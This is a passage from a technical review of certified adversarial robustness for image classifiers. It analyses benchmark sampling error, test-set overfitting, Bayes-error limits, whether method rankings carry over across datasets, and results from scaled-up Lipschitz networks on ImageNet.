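A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a network certifies a share p of n randomly drawn images, the 95% interval around its score is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10,000 images, the interval is ±0.95 points at a certified accuracy of 63% and ±0.27 at 98%. It is narrower near a ceiling, but the gaps between methods are also smaller there. For downscaled ImageNet, with 50,000 evaluation images and a score of 14%, the interval is ±0.30 points.

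If two methods were scored on separate sets of 10,000 images, their errors would combine, and the interval on the difference would be √2 times as wide as for a single score, or ±1.34 points at 63%. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP scores 64.41% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and SABR scores 63.61%. By this calculation, the 0.80-point lead could be due to chance.

But both methods were scored on the same images, and many of those images are easy or hard for both. An image that both networks certify, or that neither does, contributes nothing to the difference. Only the disagreements matter. Suppose the two methods disagree on 8% of the images, or 800 of the 10,000. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The difference between the two methods' counts would then have a standard deviation of √800, or about 28 images, and would stay within 55 images 95% of the time. The interval is therefore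 ±0.55 points:

1.96 × √(0.08/10,000) ≈ 0.0055

This is a paired comparison, so the corresponding significance test is McNemar's test. A lead of 0.80 points means that MTL-IBP certified 80 more images than SABR. If the two methods disagreed on 800 images, for example, MTL-IBP would have certified 440 of them and SABR 360, which is a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The lead stays significant as long as the methods disagree on less than about 17% of the images.

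Papers rarely report how often two methods disagree, but the average across pairs of methods can be calculated for MNIST because Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified training methods succeeded on each test image.

| Methods that certify the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images at radius 0.1 | 93 | 25 | 21 | 30 | 32 | 56 | 9,743 |
| Images at radius 0.3 | 452 | 73 | 53 | 51 | 80 | 111 | 9,180 |

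Six methods form 15 pairs. If k methods certify an image, k × (6 − k) of those pairs disagree on it. Summing over all images and dividing by 15 shows that the average pair disagrees on 73 images at 0.1 and 163 at 0.3. The paired intervals are therefore about ±0.17 and ±0.25 points, compared with ±0.35 and ±0.67 for separate samples.

At 0.1, this is enough to separate TAPS, the best method at 98.52%, from plain IBP at 98.26%, but not from the next three methods. At 0.3, all six methods lie between 93.64% and 93.95%, and only four of the 15 pairwise gaps exceed 0.25 points, each only slightly. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce about one such gap on average in 15 comparisons. Three of the four gaps involve the lowest-scoring method, so they are hardly separate evidence.

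The counts also show that the methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues calculate that if the failures were independent, there would be practically no images on which all six networks fail, yet there are 452 at 0.3. Even choosing the best of the six networks for each image would certify only 95.48% of them.

Akhtar and colleagues' test gives similar results for the other datasets in CTBENCH. The test compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error and ignores the pairing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top five methods are within 0.30 points of each other and would need to differ by 1.32 to be distinguishable. The top five span 7.30 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 6.77 on TinyImageNet, well above the thresholds of 1.35 and 1.19. These thresholds are based on all 10,000 images. By default, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of images with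 its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. That would treat 10,000 images as 100 and make the top five indistinguishable on every dataset in CTBENCH.

A dataset can separate good methods from weak ones and still be too small to confirm each new advance. De Palma lists the gains in certified accuracy from recent methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: 0.87 points for SABR, 0.14 for STAPS (a combination of SABR and TAPS), 0.50 for CC-IBP and 0.92 for CC-Dist. If the compared methods disagree on 8% of test images, the paired interval is ±0.55 points, and only the gains of SABR and CC-Dist exceed it. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty that the paired test doesn't capture.

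### Fitting to the test images

The sampling intervals assume that researchers chose the network without looking at the test images, but in practice they often use those images to choose settings. As a rough calculation, if two networks disagree on 8% of the images, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.28 points. Excluding the luck that all networks share on a given test set, each network's score has a standard deviation of about 0.20 points. Among 300 equally good settings, the luckiest would on average score about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Its score would overstate its true accuracy by nearly 0.6 points, about as much as the whole rise at 8/255 since 2021.

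Real searches are this large. Mao and colleagues needed up to 250 evaluations per benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues ran 300. The settings in a real search aren't equally good, so the calculation gives only an order of magnitude. Kaulen and colleagues saw the effect of luck when they retrained their selected networks with three random seeds and some settings from the original set of best trade-offs did worse than others in the set on both accuracies.

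Overuse also builds up from one paper to the next. For his CC-IBP and CC-Dist networks on CIFAR-10, De Palma took the weight α and the penalty on large weights from an earlier paper that had tuned directly on the evaluation images. A paper that does little tuning of its own can therefore inherit choices that suit these particular 10,000 images.

The best evidence of overuse is for CIFAR-10, where Kaulen and colleagues got worse trade-offs when they chose settings on held-out training images. As far as the main studies show, nobody has published the same test for certified training on MNIST or TinyImageNet. The latest gain on MNIST at 0.3 is 0.05 points, or five images, and could easily come from tuning. The latest gain on TinyImageNet is almost three points, which is probably too large to come from tuning.

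Hiding the test images may not help. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test data made little difference to saturation in language-model benchmarks. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks had private tests, and the study measured whether scores converged, not whether they were inflated.

### Whether the data set an unavoidable limit

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that certified accuracy has a limit that no training method can pass. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If 90% of the pictures that look a certain way show cats and 10% show dogs, the best answer is "cat", and it will be wrong 10% of the time. In general,

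Bayes error = average over inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely class)

Robustness makes the problem harder because the classifier must give the same answer everywhere within the radius around each input. Suppose inputs are points on a line, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. The classes don't overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. But at a radius of 0.1, an attacker can push any point between 0.9 and 1.1 across the boundary. Those points make up a tenth of the data, so robust accuracy can't exceed 90%.

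Zhang and Sun describe this effect as a convolution, which smears each class's distribution evenly over the allowed perturbations. They prove that the smearing never reduces the Bayes error. They then estimate the limit from the sum of two losses, the share of inputs within a given radius of the boundary between the smeared classes and the share farther away whose label is not the most likely one. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes with known equations, the limit was 85.72% and their trained network had a certified accuracy of 84.24%.

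For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they estimate a limit of 67.49% and report that the best score at the time was 62.84%. If the estimate is right, better methods could add at most 4.65 points to that score.

The estimate depends on the distribution of all possible CIFAR-10 pictures, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun approximate it by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known picture and adds up the bumps. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more and so lower the limit. With two-dimensional data, the known points can show how wide the bumps should be. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions and each class has only 5,000 training pictures, so those pictures provide very little information about the space between them.

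Most of the estimated loss comes from overlap. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, at 3.1% to 5.2% before smearing. The limit of 67.49% implies a loss of 32.51%, so ambiguous labels alone account for only a small part of it.

They acknowledge the objection that classes in real datasets may be well separated, but reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. The disagreement is good evidence that some labels are uncertain, but it doesn't show that the classes lie close together in pixel space. Two clearly labelled pictures of different classes conflict at 2/255 only if they differ by at most 4 brightness steps in each of their 3,072 values, which would make them look nearly identical.

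The formula can also give too low a limit even when the distribution is known. If class B in the example instead lies between 1.2 and 2.2, leaving a gap of 0.2, a classifier that switches at 1.1 is robust on essentially every input, so the true limit is 100%. Zhang and Sun's formula gives 97.5%, because it measures the share of inputs near the boundary after the smearing has moved some of them into the gap. Benchmarks score the original pictures, so the 67.49% is better read as an estimate than as a proven bound.

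No certified score has passed the limit. The best, 64.60%, is 2.9 points below it, but this is weak support, since certified accuracy could be low for many other reasons. Results under attack are evidence against the limit. CC-Dist networks averaged 70.62% over six runs under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the adversarially trained network used to guide their training reached 73.26%. If the limit holds, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 5.8% of the test pictures on the adversarially trained network. That is possible, but it would be a large failure for such strong attacks. A certified accuracy above about 68.4% would show that the limit is wrong, since sampling error could not explain the excess.

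The limit would also change if the guarantee allowed rare failures. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers that only need to be right for most perturbations of an input. The lower bound on their error is the Bayes-error limit for full robustness at a much smaller radius, so it restricts accuracy less than the limit for full robustness at the original radius.

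At 8/255, where the plateau is clearest, SortNet's result is direct evidence against a limit set by the data. SortNet, the specialised Lipschitz network, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on the same test images where IBP-trained networks have stalled at 35.5%. A Bayes-error limit applies to every possible classifier, so it must be at least about 40%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

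## Whether the order of methods carries over between datasets

On CIFAR-10, SortNet leads the IBP-based methods by five points at a radius of 8/255 but falls behind at 2/255. Its certified accuracy at the smaller radius is 56.94%, almost seven points below the best IBP-based method in the comparison by De Palma and colleagues.

Ranking transfer means that the order of methods in one setting (a dataset, a radius and a network) also holds in another, even if the scores and the gaps between them change. In CTBENCH, for example, MTL-IBP has a higher certified accuracy than IBP on both CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet. The gap is similar in percentage points (8.42 and 7.91), but it is 15% of IBP's score on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet.

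### How much of the lead over IBP survives common tuning

Papers that introduce a method usually copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers, which used different code, training schedules and verifiers. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. The version they published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers six certified training methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Every method uses CNN7 and the same code, random seed and verifier.

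They then tuned each method separately for certified accuracy. They tried up to seven strengths for the penalty on large weights, four weights for the robust part of the loss, and settings specific to each method, such as three IBP weights for MTL-IBP. They also fixed faults in earlier code. Some of that code used one set of batch normalization statistics for the attack and another for the loss on unmodified images, so the two parts of the loss came from slightly different networks.

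For plain IBP on MNIST at 0.3, tuning raised certified accuracy much more than the new code did. The published figure was 93.10%. The new code reached 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% after tuning.

Retuning IBP reduced the newer methods' advantage. The table shows how far the best of SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP exceeds IBP in certified accuracy.

| Setting | Lead in published results | Lead after common tuning |
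|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

After tuning, the best method's lead over IBP shrank by about 70% at the larger radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while nearly all of it remained on TinyImageNet. According to Mao and colleagues, IBP failed to certify 8.15% more images than the best method on MNIST at radius 0.3 in the published results, and 2.48% more after tuning.

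Some published claims that a method's ranking carries over between datasets don't hold once the older methods are retuned. Müller and colleagues wrote that SABR outperforms existing methods across radii on all three datasets. After retuning, SABR falls behind both IBP and CROWN-IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, and behind CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet.

### Comparing the orders

The first five rows below give certified accuracies from single runs in CTBENCH. The last three give averages over four to six runs from De Palma, who added distillation from an adversarially trained network to SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP.

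| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26% | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% | 19.82% | – |
| SABR | 98.40% | 93.68% | 63.61% | 35.34% | 20.96% | – |
| TAPS | 98.52% | 93.95% | 61.27% | 35.25% | 21.58% | – |
| STAPS | 98.47% | 93.64% | 64.21% | 35.11% | 22.31% | – |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37% | 93.90% | 64.41% | 35.41% | 27.73% | – |
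| SABR-Dist | – | – | 64.33% | 35.11% | 27.31% | – |
| MTL-Dist | – | – | 64.09% | 34.95% | 27.26% | – |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 64.43% | 35.05% | 27.61% | 14.12% |

The two groups of rows shouldn't be ranked together, because they use different verifiers, and the choice of verifier can change the order. The five CTBENCH networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rank in the reverse order when they are verified with CROWN-IBP bounds instead of branch and bound.

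Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two orders agree. It compares every pair of methods and counts the pairs that keep their order and the pairs that switch:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and on average 0 for unrelated ones. From best to worst, the five CTBENCH methods rank as follows on two of the benchmarks:

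- CIFAR-10 at 2/255: MTL-IBP, STAPS, SABR, TAPS, IBP
- TinyImageNet: MTL-IBP, STAPS, TAPS, SABR, IBP

Five methods form ten pairs. Only SABR and TAPS switch places, so τ = (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the order is MTL-IBP, SABR, IBP, TAPS, STAPS. Compared with 2/255, STAPS has dropped below SABR, TAPS and IBP, and TAPS has dropped below IBP. Four pairs have switched, so τ = (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2. The same calculation for every pair of columns gives:

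| | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | | | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | | | | 0 |

The average τ is 0.08, so knowing the order on one benchmark is usually almost no help in predicting the order on another. The exception is the 0.8 between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet, and five methods are too few to make even that convincing. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, five have a τ of at least 0.8 with any given order. A random order would therefore agree this closely 4.2% of the time, and the table has ten comparisons in which that could happen. Adding CROWN-IBP as a sixth method lowers τ to 0.6. The methods are also related, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated methods would.

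Random variation between training runs can also change the order of methods. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and published the averages. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, STAPS ranked first on average, followed by MTL-IBP, IBP, SABR and TAPS, but it ranked last in the single run. The τ between the two orders is 0, although the dataset, radius, network and settings are the same. All five averages lie within 0.43 points, so there is hardly a ranking at this radius that could carry over to another dataset. Averaging does not change the order on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet.

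Ranking the methods by standard accuracy gives a much more stable order. In the three-seed averages, the order from highest to lowest is MTL-IBP, SABR, STAPS, TAPS, IBP on CIFAR-10 at both radii and on TinyImageNet. Three unrelated orders would all match only once in 14,400 cases. But these networks were tuned for certified accuracy, so their standard accuracy partly reflects how far the chosen settings depart from plain IBP. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned for both accuracies together, SABR rather than MTL-IBP had the highest standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

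### A large gap that came from tuning

The widest gap between two of the newer methods in CTBENCH is on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP is 6.77 points ahead of SABR. This gap is far too large to be random variation, but it mostly disappears when SABR is tuned differently. De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves and reached 25.85%, against 26.09% for MTL-IBP. In De Palma's later experiments, averaged over four runs, SABR was slightly ahead, with 26.46% against 26.37%.

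A likely reason is the size of the box that SABR propagates. The original paper used 0.4 times the full radius on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues started from published values and tried only larger boxes, so they stayed at 0.4. De Palma and colleagues used 0.01, along with a stronger penalty on large weights. STAPS may be underrated in CTBENCH for the same reason, since its box there is 0.6 times the radius.

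MTL-IBP was ahead again in the wider search by Kaulen and colleagues, with 30.67% against 28.86%. Its first place on TinyImageNet may therefore be real, but its margin in CTBENCH is much too large.

The little evidence on whether the order carries over to another network is contradictory. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted the test images that each method failed to certify. With CNN7, the counts were 610 for MTL-IBP, 620 for IBP and 632 for SABR. With the smaller CNN5, they were 746, 771 and 793, which is the same order. However, three methods would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. IBP also came first in another CNN5 comparison in the same paper, with 92.88%, followed by SABR and then MTL-IBP with 92.49%. When this comparison was run with the same settings in De Palma and colleagues' code, the order reversed and IBP fell to 81.81%.

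### Radius or dataset

SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP all relax IBP, which is commonly thought to help at small radii and matter little at large ones. The CTBENCH results fit this view well if "small" and "large" refer to the two radii customary for each dataset. The distinction matters because MNIST's small radius is more than three times CIFAR-10's large one.

| Setting | Newer methods ahead of IBP | Their average lead over IBP |
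|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 0.18 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4 of 4 | 7.4 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 4 of 4 | 3.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 of 4 | −0.01 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 of 4 | 0.00 points |

On CIFAR-10, the best SABR network used a box of 0.1 times the training radius at 2/255 and 0.7 times at 8/255, and MTL-IBP's tuned settings likewise give IBP far more weight at the larger radius. The newer methods do best at the larger radius when they train much as IBP does, which may explain why their scores there are close to IBP's.

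Propagation tightness fits this pattern too. Mao and colleagues found that looser networks consistently had higher certified accuracy at the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not at the larger one.

Kaulen and colleagues provide a check that uses a different search and fewer methods. The table gives each method's highest certified accuracy in their comparison of their networks with earlier results.

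| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 64.54% | 30.67% | 35.27% | 93.73% |
| SABR | 64.44% | 28.86% | 34.96% | 93.55% |
| CROWN-IBP | 60.94% | 22.20% | 34.41% | 93.25% |
| IBP | 55.99% | 21.60% | 35.35% | 94.00% |

The methods rank in the same order in the first two columns, and the last two columns also share an order. Between these two orders, τ is 0, entirely because IBP moves from last place to first. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 therefore has the same order as TinyImageNet, while its order is uncorrelated with that of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which suggests that the radius causes the change.

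IBP's first place is uncertain. Its lead over MTL-IBP is 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.27 on MNIST, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below 0.5 as insignificant. They also conclude from all their results at 8/255 that SABR and MTL-IBP have better trade-offs where certified accuracy is highest. It is safer to conclude only that IBP stops being worse at large radii.

De Palma's results agree. He tested SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and IBP-R with and without distillation, giving eight methods and 28 pairs. Only three pairs switch order between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet, so τ is 0.79. About one random order in 360 would agree this well, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because four of the methods are extensions of the other four. For the six methods that also have CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, τ between the two radii is 0.07, and their averages at 8/255 span only 0.27 points.

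On MNIST at radius 0.1, IBP is last, as on the other small-radius benchmarks, but MTL-IBP is fourth instead of first. The four newer methods are within 0.15 points of each other, so MTL-IBP's lower rank could be chance or a real effect of the dataset.

These studies test TinyImageNet only at 1/255, so they can't show whether the differences between methods would shrink there at a larger radius, as they do on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training networks with the same methods on TinyImageNet at 4/255 would test this directly.

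### Downscaled ImageNet and its missing results

Downscaled ImageNet should be the most informative test of whether the order of methods carries over, because it is the largest dataset. De Palma and colleagues tested four related methods on it. One of them, Exp-IBP, combines the attack loss and the IBP loss by averaging their logarithms. In all four, a smaller α moves training from IBP towards the attack.

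| Method | TinyImageNet, certified | α | Downscaled ImageNet, certified | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 26.39% | 0.01 | 11.87% | 0.05 |
| Exp-IBP | 26.18% | 0.04 | 13.30% | 0.05 |
| MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 0.01 | 12.13% | 0.05 |
| SABR | 25.85% | 0.01 | 12.39% | 0.05 |

Four of the six pairs of methods switch order, so τ is −0.33, and CC-IBP falls from first to last. A likely cause is the minimum α on downscaled ImageNet (see the α columns). Networks trained with a small α take longer to verify, so De Palma and colleagues verified only those with an α of at least 0.05. That minimum is close to the α Exp-IBP used on TinyImageNet, but five times what the other three methods used. They note that the restriction favours Exp-IBP and suspect that lower values would give better results.

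De Palma later trained CC-IBP on downscaled ImageNet with an α of 0.005 and a slightly wider network. Over six runs, it averaged 13.56% certified and 26.41% standard accuracy, beating the earlier Exp-IBP result on both. The 2023 order therefore reflects what the authors could feasibly verify at least as much as the quality of the methods.

The other methods with results on this dataset are IBP, CROWN-IBP, SortNet (9.54%) and CC-Dist. Half of the 16 methods in the main comparisons, counting the four distilled versions, have no result here: TAPS, STAPS, COLT, IBP-R, AdvIBP (an earlier mixture of the attack and IBP losses), SABR-Dist, MTL-Dist and IBP-R-Dist. Only three of the five methods ranked above with Kendall's τ have results here: IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. They form three pairs, and a random order would match perfectly one time in six.

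Methods that take more computation to train are more likely to have missing results. TAPS and STAPS attack the second part of the network separately for each class, so that step takes five times as much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as with TinyImageNet's 200. In the timings that De Palma and colleagues collected, STAPS took about 3.5 days to train on TinyImageNet, and MTL-IBP took 5.4 times as long on downscaled ImageNet as on TinyImageNet. At the same ratio, STAPS would need about 19 days per run, not counting the extra attacks for the added classes. We therefore can't infer from its absence how accurate it would be.

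Missing and outdated results can both bias conclusions. Researchers are more likely to run a large experiment with a method that already did well on small datasets. Results on the large dataset then seem to confirm the earlier ranking, because the methods that might have overturned it were never tested there. Old results exaggerate progress. IBP's score on downscaled ImageNet, 6.13%, dates from 2018 and comes from a different network and training recipe. On TinyImageNet, tuning alone raised IBP from 17.87% to 21.60%, so part of its deficit on downscaled ImageNet is probably due to a lack of tuning.

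Software is no longer the main obstacle to filling these gaps. According to its PyPI page, the CTRAIN library now includes IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP and CC-Dist, so one group could run the same search on all nine. On Hugging Face, *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* offers 145 of Kaulen and colleagues' verified networks, so others could count the images on which two methods disagree. Compute remains a problem because training and verifying a network on this dataset each take days.

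CC-IBP and CC-Dist are the only pair that De Palma trained repeatedly on all three colour datasets, and their order does carry over.

| Setting | CC-Dist's gain in certified accuracy | CC-Dist's gain in standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.92 points | 1.76 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.16 points | 1.05 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.16 points | 2.55 points |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.56 points | 2.21 points |

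The 95% confidence intervals of CC-Dist and CC-IBP don't overlap except at 8/255, where the gain is only 0.16 points. A consistent gain is easier to achieve here than a stable order among rival methods, because CC-Dist is CC-IBP with one term added and both ran in the same code. Adding the same term raised the average certified accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP by 0.8 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but lowered it slightly at 8/255.

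## Evidence from certified networks that have been scaled up

The IBP-based networks in these comparisons have at most a few tens of millions of parameters and take pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Lipschitz networks now have up to two billion parameters and classify full-size ImageNet photographs, and randomized smoothing works with a classifier of any size. Both methods also have to produce a proof for each picture, though they do so without IBP, so their results help show whether certified networks in general improve with more parameters and data.

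### From a margin to a certificate

In a Lipschitz network with L = 1 under the ℓ2 norm, moving the picture by a distance r moves the list of class scores by at most r. An attacker does best by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by the same amount, which reduces the margin between them by √2 × r. For a general L, the answer is safe within

radius = margin ÷ (√2 × L)

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/√2, or 0.354. The usual ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, so this image is certified at the first two but not the third. Under ℓ∞, both scores can move by the full L × r in opposite directions, so the divisor is 2L instead of √2L.

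A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

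Most designers make L equal to 1 in every layer, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. A stack of such layers still has L = 1, so the bound doesn't grow with depth as IBP's does. Instead of using ReLU, these networks usually sort neuron values in pairs, which also preserves length.

The proof needs only the two highest scores, which running the network already produces. A larger network takes longer to run, but certification adds only one subtraction and one division per picture. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in less than a minute. Verifying De Palma's CC-IBP network on downscaled ImageNet would take an estimated nine days.

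### Why the ℓ2 scores need a separate table

Most of the large Lipschitz networks have ℓ2 certificates, while the CNN7 tables use ℓ∞. For an input with d values, an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255. This is less than one brightness step (1/255), and the benchmarks require 2 or 8 steps. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, √d is 388, and the same ℓ2 radius covers less than a tenth of a step.

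ℓ∞ certificates convert to ℓ2 just as poorly. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the entire perturbation on a single input value. A certified accuracy of 70% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore cannot be ranked against 35% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

### Larger networks with a fixed training time

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven ways of building layers with L = 1. They put each into the same convolutional network at four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and gave every network the same training time of 2, 10 or 24 hours on one GPU. They chose the learning rate and weight penalty from 16 random trials scored on a held-out tenth of the training images. The table gives certified accuracy after 24 hours at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. LOT's largest network did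 not fit into 80 GB of GPU memory.

| Layer type | CIFAR-10, smallest | CIFAR-10, second largest | CIFAR-10, largest | TinyImageNet, smallest | TinyImageNet, second largest | TinyImageNet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 59.1% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 18.1% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| BCOP | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% | 13.8% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Cayley | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 17.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
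| CPL | 62.5% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 18.9% | 20.3% | 20.1% |
| LOT | 63.4% | 58.7% | – | 20.8% | 18.1% | – |
| SLL | 61.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 16.6% | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| SOC | 61.3% | 66.3% | 65.4% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% |

Growing from the smallest to the second-largest network raised certified accuracy for every layer type except LOT. Growing further to the largest network lowered it in 14 of 18 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy followed a similar pattern. For SOC on CIFAR-10, it was 74.1% at the smallest size and 76.9% at the two largest sizes.

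These declines don't establish a limit on useful size, because a larger network completes fewer passes in 24 hours. Prach and colleagues fixed the time deliberately, so that enlarging a network wouldn't automatically improve its score. They measured the best size for one GPU-day, and the best size could well be larger with more training time.

The experiment also tests whether a ranking of methods unrelated to IBP carries over between datasets. With each layer type at its best size, 14 of the 21 pairs keep their order from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, six switch and one is tied on CIFAR-10. Kendall's τ is 0.38, which is modest but higher than the average of 0.08 among the IBP-based methods. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, CPL was clearly the best, and SOC, which led on CIFAR-10, dropped in the ranking.

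### Full-size ImageNet

Hu, Zou and colleagues first had to make depth useful. The usual bound on a residual block's Lipschitz constant L is 1 plus the L of the layers that the shortcut skips. Like IBP, this bound does not account for partial cancellation between the two terms. In their design, LiResNet, the shortcut skips only one convolution, and the nonlinear step comes after the addition. The whole block is therefore a single linear operation, so its L can be estimated directly.

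With 256 channels, they trained three kinds of network at three depths on CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The plain network got worse with depth, much as plain IBP networks do beyond seven layers. Changing how the shortcut joins the block made performance improve slightly with depth instead, with the same dataset and loss function.

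The earlier loss pushed away only the runner-up class, which becomes a bigger problem as the number of classes grows. Early in training, the runner-up changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of images on TinyImageNet, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. A new loss, EMMA, pushes all the wrong classes away together. It added 0.1 points for LiResNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on TinyImageNet, so a researcher who had tested it only on CIFAR-10 would probably have discarded it.

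With both changes, LiResNet became the first network with non-probabilistic certificates on full-size ImageNet, according to its developers. Two later designs improved on it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced BRONet, which uses an orthogonal layer that needs less computation and a loss that stops pushing for larger margins on images where the margin is already large. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed convolutions altogether. LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel horizontally or vertically, which leaves vector lengths unchanged, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The optimizer keeps these matrices orthogonal as it updates them, so training avoids the computationally heavy conversions that limited earlier networks.

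| Network on ImageNet | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated pictures | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
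| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Size explains only part of this progress. BRONet scores 2.6 points higher than LiResNet with the same number of parameters. Training on two million generated images then brought BRONet within half a point of a LipNeXt network 23 times its size, which was trained without them. LipNeXt's lead is larger in standard accuracy and at a radius of 1, although the only other result at that radius is from a much smaller LiResNet.

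The cleanest evidence on size comes from a smaller experiment. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, keeping the depth at 32 blocks and changing only the width. The parameter counts are approximate.

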